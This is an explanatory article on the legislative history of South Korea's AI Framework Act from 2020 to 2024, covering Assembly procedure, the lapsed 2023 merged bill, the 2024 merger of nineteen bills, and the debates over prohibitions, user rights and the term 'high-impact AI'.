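# The legislative history of South Korea's AI Framework Act, 2020 to 2024

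## How a Korean bill becomes law, and the science ministry's part in it

The Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trust (the Act, sometimes translated as the AI Basic Act) is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. It provides state support for the AI industry and imposes duties on companies whose systems operate in sensitive fields. The National Assembly, a single-chamber parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, more than four years after the first AI bill in July 2020.

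The National Assembly took two attempts to pass the AI Framework Act. The 21st Assembly, which sat from 2020 to 2024, merged seven AI bills into one text in February 2023, but that text lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. The 22nd Assembly merged nineteen bills in November 2024, and the result became the Act. Knowing how the Assembly merges bills and what happens to unfinished ones makes these two outcomes easier to follow.

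### From ten signatures to promulgation

The government or a group of at least ten National Assembly members can introduce a bill. *법률안의 국회심의* (2026), the chapter on the Assembly in the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처) manual for officials, describes the next steps. The Speaker reports the bill to the plenary and refers it to a standing committee. For a new statute, the choice of committee depends on the bill's content and on which ministry would administer it. AI bills like those that became the Act go to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT committee), which oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT).

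The committee stage is longer for a new statute than for an amendment. The chair publishes the bill for comment for at least fifteen days, and the committee must wait twenty days after referral before taking it up, unless it votes that the matter is urgent and unavoidable. The sponsor then explains the bill. The committee's expert staff, who are Assembly employees, not politicians, report on the bill's purpose and problems, and members receive that report at least 48 hours ahead. After a general debate, the committee holds a public hearing, unless it votes to skip it, and then sends the bill to a subcommittee.

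Most of the negotiation over wording happens in that bill-review subcommittee. Its members can amend the bill or write a replacement, and they can call witnesses and demand documents from the government. The full committee then reviews the text article by article, a step it cannot skip for a new statute, and votes. Next, the bill goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its legal form, and then to the plenary. If the plenary adopts it, the president has fifteen days to promulgate it or send it back.

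If a later bill bears directly on bills already in the subcommittee, the chair may send it straight there after consulting the parties' lead members on the committee, with no explanation, staff report or general debate. The later bill can therefore join a merger that is already well under way.

According to the Ministry of Government Legislation, members hardly ever object in the plenary to a bill that a standing committee has passed, so most bills are practically law before the plenary vote.

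### The committee alternative

When several bills deal with one subject, the committee usually replaces them with a text of its own, called a committee alternative. In the manual's example, one government bill and three members' bills to amend the Road Traffic Act are pending in the same committee. The committee combines the four into a single alternative and discards the originals. The committee's chair is the alternative's formal proposer, regardless of what the chair personally contributed.

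Suppose one of the three members had proposed a lower speed limit near schools, and the committee copied that article into the alternative. The Assembly's records would still list the member's bill as discarded, even though its one article was now law. The Korean label for such bills means roughly "discarded, reflected in the alternative". A bill that supplied most of the final text gets the same label as one that supplied a sentence, so only a comparison of the texts can show how much each contributed. Committees rarely reject a bill outright. According to the Ministry of Government Legislation, when a committee votes not to send a bill to the plenary, it has usually just adopted an alternative.

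### The Legislation and Judiciary Committee

Bills from every other committee must pass through the Legislation and Judiciary Committee before reaching the plenary. That committee reviews what Korean lawyers call a bill's "system" and "wording". In the system review, it checks whether the bill is constitutional, whether it conflicts with other statutes and whether its articles contradict one another. In the wording review, it checks for inaccurate or inconsistent legal terms.

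The committee must wait five days after receiving a bill before taking it up, unless it votes that there is an urgent and unavoidable reason not to. Since an amendment in September 2021, the National Assembly Act has expressly forbidden the committee to go beyond the system and wording of another committee's bill and review its substance.

The Democratic Party, which had just won a very large majority, had wanted to go further and abolish the system review altogether as part of its plans for reforming the chamber, Jeon reported in *The Democratic Party's First Bill of the 21st National Assembly*. The review survived, and the ban on reviewing a bill's substance is probably weaker than it sounds. The review can still cover whether a bill is constitutional and whether it conflicts with other statutes, so a member who dislikes a policy can often object on those grounds.

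The committee can also delay a bill by not meeting. If it has not finished its review within sixty days and has no good reason, the chair of the committee that sent the bill can ask the Speaker to put it before the plenary. If the parties' lead members on the sending committee do not all agree, three fifths of that committee's members must support the request in a secret ballot. The Speaker and the party leaders then have up to thirty days to agree. If they do not, the plenary votes on whether to take up the bill. This process may well be too slow near the end of a term.

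### Lapse, and how to read the passage rate

A bill lapses if it is still pending when the Assembly's four-year term ends. To revive it, someone must introduce it again in the next Assembly, where it starts from the first stage even if a subcommittee had already agreed on the full text.

The 21st Assembly ended on 29 May 2024. Asia Economy's *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%* gives its totals as of that day, taken from the Assembly's legislative information system. Over four years the Assembly received 25,857 bills, more than any previous Assembly. It passed 2,963, as tabled or with amendments, and disposed of 9,479 in all. The remaining 16,400 or so lapsed, including the AI bill and a bill against leaks of industrial technology. The latter had little opposition in either camp, but it was waiting for a place on the agenda of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee,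 which did not convene.

The 11.4 per cent passage rate in the headline is the lowest on record, down from 25.5 per cent in the 17th Assembly. Asia Economy blames four years of confrontation between the parties. But the rate understates how much of what members proposed became law, because merged bills count as failures. In the road traffic example, the Assembly would have received five bills, the four originals and the alternative, and passed one. The passage rate would be 20 per cent even if the alternative contained everything the four sponsors had asked for.

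The Assembly disposed of 6,516 more bills than it passed. Some of these will have been withdrawn, rejected or vetoed. If committees worked as the manual describes, most were merged into other bills.

A second set of figures supports this. *LegiGPT* (Yun and Lee, 2025), a study of party politics in transport bills, counts only 23,655 bills and 1,359 approvals for the same Assembly. The smaller total appears to cover only members' bills, since Bizhankook's *Bills Proposed by 22nd National Assembly Reach All-Time High* compares the number of bills proposed by members of the next Assembly with the same figure. If so, fewer than 6 per cent of members' bills passed under their sponsors' names. The other 1,600 or so successful bills would have come from the government and from committee chairs, whose bills include the content of merged bills.

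Newspapers sometimes use "passage rate" for the share of bills disposed of in any way, not just those approved. Asia Economy's *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate at 36%, Worst Record* does this, and its figure is three times the share approved in the same Assembly. 배영덕's *의원발의법률안 심사에서 대안반영폐기법률안의 처리에 관한 검토*, a study of bills discarded after being incorporated into an alternative, traces the habit of judging the Assembly by the share of bills it approves to the period before the 12th Assembly. The chamber then mainly approved bills that the executive had prepared, so the share approved was a sensible test.

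### How a ministry can shape a law without tabling one

A ministry that wants a law can ask the government to introduce it, but that route is demanding. The National Assembly Act, as translated by the National Assembly Budget Office, requires the government to tell the Assembly by 31 January which bills it plans for the year. The State Council, South Korea's cabinet, must deliberate on the text (Ministry of Government Legislation, 2026). The president then signs the bill, and the prime minister and the responsible ministers countersign it.

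A member's bill needs ten signatures. The manual lists four ways in which such bills come about:

- The member drafts the text.
- The member builds the bill on a text that the government or a third party has supplied.
- An interest group brings its own draft and submits it through a member.
- A party's policy staff write the bill, and the party approves it before a member tables it.

The second of these, the one that matters for MSIT, is an ordinary practice that an official handbook lists without comment. A ministry's involvement in a member's bill does not indicate anything irregular. The practice has critics, however. A master's thesis from Sogang University, *의원발의 법률안에 대한 입법절차 및 통제에 대한 고찰* (2021), treats members' bills as a means of avoiding regulatory review and recommends a permanent body to examine them more strictly.

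Officials have another chance to influence a bill once it is in committee. Members can summon the responsible minister or senior officials to ask how the law would work in practice, even when the bill came from a legislator rather than the government. The subcommittee can also require reports from the government while it rewrites the text. An official who tells the subcommittee that an article is unworkable has a fair chance of getting it changed.

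This makes it difficult to tell from a bill who drafted it. A member's bill carries the names of its sponsors and supporters, and a committee alternative carries the chair's name. A sponsor must attach a statement of reasons and, if the bill costs money, a cost estimate, but none of the compulsory papers listed in the manual identifies the drafter. MSIT's contribution has to be traced through committee minutes, the ministry's public statements, or what it had asked for in its policy papers.

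### MSIT's policy papers of 2020 and 2021

MSIT produced three such papers around the time of the first AI bills: a set of AI ethics standards dated 23 December 2020, a roadmap for legal reform issued with other ministries the next day, and a strategy for trustworthy AI in 2021. Only the roadmap is devoted to legislation, and it does not include a general AI law.

*인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), by the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동), lists thirty tasks. A group of forty academics and lawyers had worked on them over 29 meetings between March and September. Seventeen tasks concern AI in general, under the headings of data, algorithms, legal personality, liability and ethics. The other thirteen cover specific fields such as medicine, finance and employment. This version predates the meeting, chaired by the prime minister, that finalized the plan, but the same thirty tasks appear in 張睿暎's (2021)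 abridged Japanese translation of the published roadmap, *2020年12月24日公表された韓国の「人工知能の法・制度・規制整備ロードマップ」*.

The ministries were willing to legislate. Their tasks involved 28 changes to statutes, six guidelines and four changes in administrative practice, and they planned several new acts, including one on data and one on digital inclusion. They intended these as separate fixes. For a basic law, they pointed to the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which had come into force two weeks earlier and which they described as the basic legislation for the AI era. They conceded, however, that planning for AI-specific law had so far been somewhat weak.

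Where AI posed risks, the ministries preferred to start with non-binding guidelines and self-regulation. For example, they argued that direct government regulation of algorithms would discourage development and reduce the benefits of AI, so companies should monitor their own systems. They planned to issue a guideline in 2021 and to amend the informatization act from 2023 only if necessary. They also wrote that AI ethics principles should take the form of standards rather than law. The ethics standards of 23 December drew on a comparison of 25 sets of principles from Korea and abroad, and were meant for everyone involved with AI, from developers to users.

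They also mentioned a wider programme of rewriting existing rules on a "comprehensive negative" basis, under which a new product is legal unless a rule forbids it. The programme had identified 583 rules to change. Some of the AI bills contain a closely related principle, "permit first, regulate later".

The ministries' caution is clearest on high-risk AI, because they already had the power to act. Article 21 of the informatization act lets the science minister set binding technical standards for technology that closely affects people's lives or physical safety. MSIT had held off because it considered neither the technology nor the market mature enough. The roadmap scheduled the standards for the second half of 2022 and gave emergency stop switches and access logs as examples of what they might require. The ministries knew that others were moving faster, and cited the European Commission's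 white paper of February 2020, which proposed legislation for high-risk AI that included checks before a product reached the market.

Each responsible ministry had until the second quarter of 2021 to write a plan for its tasks. MSIT led or shared fourteen of the thirty tasks, including the data act, the guidelines on algorithms and the high-risk standards. By that deadline, the first bill for a general AI law had been before the Assembly for almost a year.

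## The seven bills of the 21st Assembly and why they lapsed

Lee Sang-min of the Democratic Party introduced the first of the 21st Assembly's AI bills in July 2020, less than two months after members took their seats. Both MSIT and the OECD (2026) date the start of the Act's history to that month. Six other members introduced bills over the next two and a half years.

| Tabled | Lead sponsor | Party at the time | Title |
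| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | Lee Sang-min | Democratic Party | AI research and development, industrial promotion and ethical responsibility |
| September 2020 | Yang Hyang-ja | Democratic Party | Fostering the AI industry |
| October 2020 | Min Hyung-bae | Democratic Party | Framework act on AI technology |
| July 2021 | Jeong Pil-mo | Democratic Party | Fostering AI and establishing a foundation for trust |
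| July 2021 | Lee Yong-bin | Democratic Party | Artificial intelligence |
| November 2021 | Yoon Young-chan | Democratic Party | Algorithms and artificial intelligence |
| December 2022 | Yoon Doo-hyun | People Power Party | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust |

*인공지능의 FATE(공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점* (박, 2023), a National Assembly Research Service briefing, lists these seven bills as the sources of one merged text. Their titles roughly show how the subject changed. Yang and Min wrote about industry and technology, and Lee Sang-min added ethical responsibility. "Trust" first appears in Jeong's title, in the year MSIT published its strategy for trustworthy AI. Yoon Doo-hyun was the only sponsor from the People Power Party, which held the presidency by the time of his bill.

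Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* and *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* both start the story in December 2022, probably because the merged text had no number of its own. The full committee had not yet proposed it as a committee alternative when the law firm Shin & Kim surveyed pending AI bills in June 2023. That survey, *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향*, gives the title of the merged text but the number and date of Yoon Doo-hyun's bill (18726, tabled on 7 December 2022). Anyone who took the date from that entry would have missed the six earlier bills.

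### The text of February 2023

On 13 February 2023, BSA, a lobby group for software companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, sent comments to the Science and ICT committee and to MSIT (BSA, 2023). BSA understood that both were in the final stage of reviewing a merged AI bill, and that Yoon Doo-hyun's bill would be its basis. The bill-review subcommittee approved the merged text the next day. The merged bill's title combined the first half of Yoon's title with the second half of Jeong's.

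The letter is also the best evidence of what MSIT did. BSA was an outsider with a commercial interest, but it had been filing comments on Korean AI legislation since March 2022. It asked both MSIT and the committee to change particular definitions in the draft, which suggests that ministry officials were working on the wording, though the letter does not show which articles they wrote.

Much of the merged text was about promoting AI. The government would draw up a basic AI plan every three years, set up an AI committee, and support research and development. The text also provided a legal basis for AI ethics principles, which the ministries had not wanted in 2020.

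The text also included the principle of "permit first, regulate later". Shin & Kim describe the clause as allowing companies to research AI and launch AI services by default, with the state regulating only where a problem arose.

The exception was high-risk-area AI. Yoon Doo-hyun's bill, which BSA quotes at length, defined it as AI in a listed field that might significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The list covered:

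- the supply of energy and drinking water
- health care, and separately medical devices
- the safe running of nuclear facilities
- the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions with a large effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening

The government could add further fields by presidential decree.

A company offering a product that used such AI had to tell users beforehand, for example on its website or in the manual. A company unsure whether its system belonged to the category could ask the science minister, who had to answer and could consult an expert panel. The minister could also publish guidelines with criteria and examples.

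According to Shin & Kim, the merged text also required companies to take measures to make high-risk-area AI trustworthy. This duty probably came in with the merger. BSA discussed such a duty only as something the final bill might include, and suggested wording in case it did.

Sources disagree on how far the text got. According to *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, the full Science and ICT committee passed the text on 14 February 2023. That is almost certainly wrong. 박, writing inside the Assembly nearly five months later, reports that the text had passed the bill-review subcommittee and mentions no further vote. A vote by the full committee would also have produced a committee alternative with its own number, but Shin & Kim were still using the number of Yoon's bill at the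 end of June.

### Objections from industry, civic groups and lawyers

BSA did not oppose the bill as a whole. Its main objection was that the bill did not distinguish between companies that develop AI and companies that use it in their own products. A developer often cannot know how its customers will train or deploy a system, so it may be unable to meet a duty to warn the final user. BSA read the notice article as already applying to the company offering the product, and agreed with that. It wanted the bill to define the two roles and assign every duty to one or both.

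BSA also worried that the list of fields would cover harmless software, such as a payroll program at an energy company. On a literal reading, the bill already excluded such software, since a system had to be in a listed field and also threaten life, safety or basic rights. BSA wanted the text to state both conditions explicitly and to require a risk of direct and substantial harm. It also proposed replacing the label "high-risk-area AI" with "high-risk AI", to shift attention from the sector to the function. Shin & Kim's summary of the merged text still has the old label, which is unsurprising because BSA's letter arrived a day before the vote.

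Asia Economy reported that civic groups, on the other side, strongly opposed the "permit first" clause, and it predicted the same dispute in the next Assembly. If the state waits for a problem before it regulates, someone has to be harmed first, and a person wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never find out.

The government responded with an argument about competition. Shin & Kim describe a belief within the government that the United States and China were already ahead, and that a legal system built around regulation could endanger the country's "AI sovereignty". Supporters could also point to the duties for high-risk-area AI, which would have applied from the start, although a duty to tell people that a system is in use does little for someone the system has treated unfairly.

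A rival bill on AI liability, which was not one of the seven, was tabled two weeks after the subcommittee's vote and went much further. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) provides a translation. The bill would have let anyone develop or use AI, but required the government to restrict AI that harmed, or was likely to harm, people's lives, bodies or property. Covering likely harm removes most of the objection to the "permit first" approach, because the government would not have to wait for an injury. The bill also separated developers from companies that use AI, as BSA had asked, and required developers of high-risk AI to assess risks, keep records and ensure human supervision. Users could demand explanations and raise objections, and a mediation committee would hear disputes. Neither 박 nor Shin & Kim mentions comparable rights for users in the merged text.

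The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had been pressing for protections of this kind since 2020. That year it gave an opinion on an earlier bill to promote the AI industry, which an independent member had introduced in November 2019 and which lapsed with the 20th Assembly. Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the Commission thought AI development could bring discrimination, surveillance and rights violations, and wanted the Assembly to include human rights protections in any law promoting it. The Commission issued an opinion on the merged bill in July 2023, when the full committee could still have changed the text. The ethics principles and the notice duty met a small part of what it had asked for in 2020.

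A different criticism concerned the idea of a general AI law. In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, counts South Korea, Canada and Brazil among the countries that modelled their bills on the EU's AI Act. Park calls this the horizontal approach. It treats AI systems as alike, looks for shared causes of harm, such as opacity, and imposes one package of rules on all high-risk systems.

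Park thinks the premise is mistaken, because AI mostly reproduces problems that each field already had, such as safety in driving and fairness in credit scoring. On this view, a country that weighs costs against benefits cannot justify making every high-risk system meet every requirement on safety, fairness, accuracy, robustness and privacy. Park would sort AI by the task it performs and give each kind its own aims, such as fairness and explainability for systems that allocate jobs or credit, and accuracy and explainability for those used in punishment. Park would rely on international technical standards for the measurements.

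This is a good argument against the EU Act, but a weaker one against the Korean text of February 2023. That text shared the EU's basic design, a single law with a high-risk category, but its requirements were much lighter. According to 박, the EU bill as it stood in mid-2023 banned some uses outright and required high-risk systems to have risk management, automatic logs and an assessment of their effect on basic rights. The Korean duties described in the summaries are limited to advance notice and unspecified measures to ensure trustworthiness.

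박's briefing also partly answers Park, though it was not written as a reply. 박 sees a social consensus forming that AI needs some regulation, and recommends introducing controls in stages because nobody can predict how far the technology will develop. 박 adds that the rules will work only if the government has the capacity to test AI systems, investigate companies and enforce the law, a condition the other critics paid less attention to.

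Meanwhile, the Assembly was already legislating in the way Park prefers. On 14 March 2023, an amended Personal Information Protection Act gave people the right to demand an explanation when a fully automated decision seriously affects their rights or duties. Koreans gained one of the liability bill's protections through privacy law while the general AI bill made no progress.

### What happened to the permit-first clause

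While the bill was pending, MSIT kept to the gradual approach of its earlier policy papers. It had issued a voluntary self-assessment checklist and a voluntary guide for developers in February 2022. In May 2023 it announced a charter of digital rights due that September, and during the year it began building evaluation schemes for particular AI products and services. None of this work depended on the bill, which may have made the delay easier for the ministry to accept.

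Opinion was moving away from the permit-first approach. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recounts that legislators began with that approach and that concerns about generative AI came later. The timing supports this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a week before Yoon Doo-hyun tabled the last of the seven bills, and the subcommittee finished merging the bills within three months.

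Even so, the "permit first" clause seems to have stayed in the bill until the bill lapsed in May 2024, when Asia Economy still listed it among the provisions. The ministry or the parties may have been ready to drop it by then, but the committee had not adopted a replacement for the February 2023 text. Two of the 2024 bills revived the clause.

### Fifteen months without a vote

The bill's next vote was due in the full Science and ICT committee, but it never took place. Asia Economy later recalled speculation in May 2024 that the parties would reach a last-minute agreement, but they did not. The bill could not go before the Assembly's final plenary on 28 May because major standing committees had not met, according to Asia Economy's *Farewell 21st National Assembly... K-Chips and AI Bills Also Disappear*. The Assembly's term ended the next day.

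Lack of time is the weakest explanation. The subcommittee's text waited 470 days, and the compulsory waiting periods for the remaining stages add up to a small fraction of that. The average pace of legislation supports the argument slightly better. Asia Economy puts the average time from tabling to plenary approval in the 21st Assembly at 599 days. At that pace, Yoon's bill, tabled on 7 December 2022, would have passed in late July 2024, two months too late. But the subcommittee had done the slowest part of the work in the first ten weeks, and the other six bills were much older.

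The general election of April 2024 cannot explain much either, because the bill had already been stuck for fourteen months by then. Seven weeks of the term remained after the vote, but campaigning and the departure of defeated members probably made a late deal harder.

Disagreement over content is a more plausible explanation. Civic groups disliked the central principle, and the Human Rights Commission had intervened. The text was also quickly becoming outdated. Shin & Kim list ten other AI-related bills from the four months or so after the subcommittee's vote, on matters such as labelling AI-made content, telling job applicants about AI in recruitment, and manipulated opinion polls. A committee chair had reason to wonder whether a text agreed in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release was still the right one.

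The dispute was not between the parties, since members of both had sponsored the source bills and the subcommittee had agreed on a text. If the "permit first" provision was the obstacle, the full committee had more than a year in which it could have removed it and passed the rest.

The remaining explanation is the committee's other business. The Science and ICT committee also oversees broadcasting, and in 2023 the parties were fighting over three bills on who controls the public broadcasters. In March, a month after the AI vote, the committee's Democratic majority sent those bills straight to the plenary over the People Power Party's objections. The Assembly passed them in November and the president vetoed them in December. A committee this divided was unlikely to make progress on a bill that nobody urgently needed. It also failed to finish a bill, supported by the government and resisted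 by the opposition, to repeal the limits on mobile phone subsidies.

The dispute over broadcasting cannot fully explain why the AI bill lapsed, because bills in other committees lapsed too. These included a bill against industrial leaks and an extension of tax credits for chipmakers, which stalled in the finance committee despite little dispute between the parties. Nobody seems to have voted against the AI bill at any stage. The most likely explanation is that conflict between the parties, which was especially bitter in the committee handling the AI bill, kept it off the agenda, and that criticism of the "permit first" principle gave members little reason to push for it.

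Asia Economy reported that only one of the seven sponsors, Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the 22nd Assembly.

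## The nineteen bills of 2024 and their merger

Soon after the 22nd Assembly opened, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, then the governing party, introduced its first AI bill, the 53rd bill of the term. Eighteen more AI bills followed by the third week of November 2024. Of the nineteen, Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts five from the People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two with backing from both sides.

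| Sponsors | Pending on 31 October 2024 | Tabled later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People Power Party (5) | Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sik, Kim Seong-won, Bae Jun-young | Jung Hee-yong |
| Opposition (12) | Cho In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hun-ki, Kim Woo-young | Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
| Cross-party (2) | None | Cho Seung-rae, Lee In-seon |

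Much of the material in the 2024 bills came from earlier ones. Min Hyung-bae reused the title of his 2020 bill. Ahn, Cho In-cheol and Kim Seong-won all took the title of Yoon Doo-hyun's 2022 bill, and Cho and Kim, who belonged to opposing parties, submitted bills numbered only two apart. In *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), the law firm Lee & Ko compared the first eleven bills and found their basic structure much like that of the lapsed bills.

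Three of the eight later bills appear in Shin & Kim's bulletin for 11 to 17 November, which describes them as measures to promote the AI industry. Their sponsors were Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young and Choi Min-hee, who chaired the Science and ICT committee. None could have completed the usual twenty-day wait before the bill-review subcommittee met on 21 November. Presumably, either they went straight into the merger as related bills or the committee voted that they were urgent.

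Lee Hae-min clearly contributed to the Act by proposing the term "high-impact AI". The other seven late bills are harder to link to anything in the Act, because the first eleven already covered most of its subjects. The later bills may have mattered mainly because they gave more members a share in the result.

### Where the bills differed

The fullest comparison of the eleven bills is the article-by-article one in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, an opinion dated 31 October 2024 from four civil-society groups critical of the bills: People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. The last two later published *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, an account of the whole process by Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025). The table combines both documents with Shin & Kim's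 summary of the Act.

| Point | The eleven bills | The Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited AI | Only Kwon Chil-seung's | No prohibition |
| Users' rights to an explanation and to object | Only Hwang Hee's | Explanation, as a basic principle (Article 3); no procedure for objecting |
| General-purpose models | Only Kim Woo-young's | No such category; safety duties for systems above a training-compute threshold (Article 32) |
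| Impact assessment | Only Lee Hun-ki's, as a duty to make an effort | A duty to make an effort (Article 35) |
| AI safety institute | Ahn Cheol-soo's and Jeong Jeom-sik's | Included (Article 12) |
| Permit first, regulate later | Kim Seong-won's and Kim Woo-young's | Left out |
| National AI committee | Under the president in five, under the prime minister in five, none in Hwang Hee's | Under the president (Article 7) |
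| Penalty for breaching high-risk duties | None | Fine for ignoring a corrective order (Articles 40 and 43) |

The provisions in the bills did not divide neatly by party, although The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reports that the People Power Party put industrial promotion first and the Democratic Party put safety first. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party wanted both the "permit first" clause and special rules for the largest models, and Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party proposed the compute threshold.

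Hwang Hee's bill shared the main features of the AI liability bill of 2023, including users' rights to an explanation and to object. A user of high-risk AI could also refuse the service and ask for the relevant records. If the company withheld them, the user could apply for an order to produce them. The Act keeps the right to an explanation, within what is technically and reasonably feasible, and extends it to anyone affected by a system's decision. But Chang and colleagues criticize the Act for providing no remedy. A rejected job applicant can complain to MSIT but has no way under the Act to make the company reconsider.

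For general-purpose models, the committee followed Jeong's bill. Kim Woo-young's bill would have required developers of high-risk foundation models to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity. Jeong's instead required providers of generative AI trained with more than a set amount of computation to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. Article 32 applies similar duties to any AI system above the threshold, which the government sets by decree. Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, on the day of the committee vote, that models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini were likely to fall outside the law, though under the text this depended on the threshold.

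The government had effectively chosen a presidential committee over a prime-ministerial one before the merger. It launched a National AI Committee, chaired by the president, on 26 September, and the Act later gave that body a legal basis.

The core duties were much less contentious. Eight of the eleven bills had similar articles on what a company must do with high-risk-area AI. In Jeong's version, it had to:

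- manage risks
- keep documents showing what it had done
- explain the system's results, main criteria and training data as far as technically possible
- protect users
- keep the system under human supervision
- follow anything further that the national committee decided

All six items reappear in Article 34 of the Act. Since so many bills shared them, they probably came from a common draft, most likely the 2023 merged text.

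### The argument over minimal regulation

The Science and ICT committee held its public hearing on 24 September. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, asked for a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could refine later. Companies had reason to want some law, because several ministries were pursuing their own AI policies without a common standard. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, thought the law should contain only principles common to every sector, with separate rules for each field. His position was close to Sangchul Park's. Many other participants also wanted only essential provisions. Yoo Seung-ik of PSPD argued that the law needed effective enforcement.

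According to the four groups, MSIT argued that Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum. The ministry also argued that penalties required a social consensus, and the groups asked why the other articles did not require one.

The groups answered the "early stage" argument with recent cases. An industrial robot had crushed a worker to death in November 2023 after mistaking the worker for a box. KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call-centre advisers after introducing an AI advice service. The robot case supports the groups' request to add dangerous machinery to the high-risk list. The bank case is weaker evidence, since none of the duties the groups proposed would have stopped a bank from replacing its staff.

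Their argument about industrial support was better. The informatization act already allowed the state to promote AI, and MSIT had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. If the state could already support the industry, the main thing a new law could add was obligations on companies.

The Act met some of the groups' smaller requests. Most of the bills defined AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, which the groups said was broad enough to cover old translation software. The Act uses the OECD's definition instead. It also defines "affected persons", whom the groups wanted to distinguish from users. The groups had asked for rules on AI in education, and the Act lists the assessment of school pupils among its regulated fields. Chang and colleagues count all three as improvements on Jeong's bill, though this does not prove that the groups'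 opinion caused them.

### Five hours on 21 November

The parties' policy chiefs agreed on an AI law on 13 November. Asia Economy reported the agreement but not its terms, so much of the wording was probably still undecided when the subcommittee met eight days later.

Many members and staff came to that meeting after three days of hearings on the nominee to head KBS, the public broadcaster. The subcommittee took five hours to approve the merged AI bill, the repeal of the phone subsidy law and a digital inclusion bill. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that the two sides had discussed the AI bills only once before, on 3 September. Chang and colleagues count two subcommittee meetings in all, which is consistent with that report if the September discussion was the first. Some people on the committee had not expected a decision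 that day.

The next day, PSPD questioned whether one or two closed reviews could have been enough. Asia Economy contrasted the process with the EU's, which took three years from the Commission's proposal to the final law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the subcommittee, because many of the articles had been in circulation since 2023. But Chang and colleagues, citing the minutes, report that members had hardly debated those articles in 2023 either. Some of the text was also new on the day.

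The full committee approved the merged text on 26 November. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the vote was unanimous. The merged text, a committee alternative formally proposed by Choi Min-hee, replaced all nineteen bills. According to Asia Economy's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act*, a plenary vote was expected as early as 28 November.

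Most of the alternative concerned institutions and support for industry. In the official English version of the Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025), Articles 6 to 26 cover planning, public bodies, research, data and business support, and only Articles 31 to 36 contain companies' main duties. Article 26 provides for an industry association, which the four groups had opposed as a likely lobby. Its name comes from Ahn Cheol-soo's bill.

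### Why the Act prohibits no AI

Kwon Chil-seung, a former minister for small businesses and start-ups, was the only sponsor to propose a prohibition. In Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*, he compared AI to a kitchen knife, since the law lets people make knives but forbids stabbing anyone with them. He also thought companies had more to fear from no rules than from imperfect ones, which the Assembly could quickly revise.

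Kwon's bill prohibited AI that seriously threatened human dignity, peace or safety, and left the government to name the prohibited types by decree. The bill itself set out the exceptions, which allowed prohibited AI, with the national committee's approval, to help find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks or catch criminals. The four groups welcomed the idea of a ban but wanted the statute to name the prohibited systems and attach a narrow exception to each.

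There are three overlapping explanations on record for dropping the prohibition. Asia Economy attributes the omission to industry's fear of excessive regulation. According to Chang and colleagues, the government argued that only the EU had such prohibitions and that they could hold back Korean companies. Lee Hae-min defended the omission in Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, arguing that a legislator cannot regulate imagination and that a framework law leaves room for specific laws later.

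Lee's argument is the least convincing, because the systems the EU prohibits are real. The four groups pointed to Clearview AI, a US company that had built a facial recognition database from images on the internet. They also argued that prohibiting a product becomes harder once companies have invested in it. None of the three explanations mentions that the one bill with a prohibition did not name any prohibited system, so the subcommittee's members would have had to write the list themselves.

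The Act has no prohibited tier, which makes its scheme simpler than the EU's four levels of risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) notes that most of the Act's obligations apply to high-impact AI, and that it also sets transparency duties for generative AI.

### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

Nine of the eleven bills used the old label, "high-risk-area AI". Kwon and Hwang Hee preferred "high-risk AI", as BSA had in 2023. The four groups now also wanted "high-risk AI", because not every system in a sensitive field is dangerous. The committee instead chose Lee Hae-min's term, "high-impact AI".

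Lee, a former Google employee in the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller opposition party, conceded that the two terms covered much the same industries but saw a philosophical difference between them. In Lee's view, a law about risk tends to cover companies and their users, and can leave out other people affected by a system, such as a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model.

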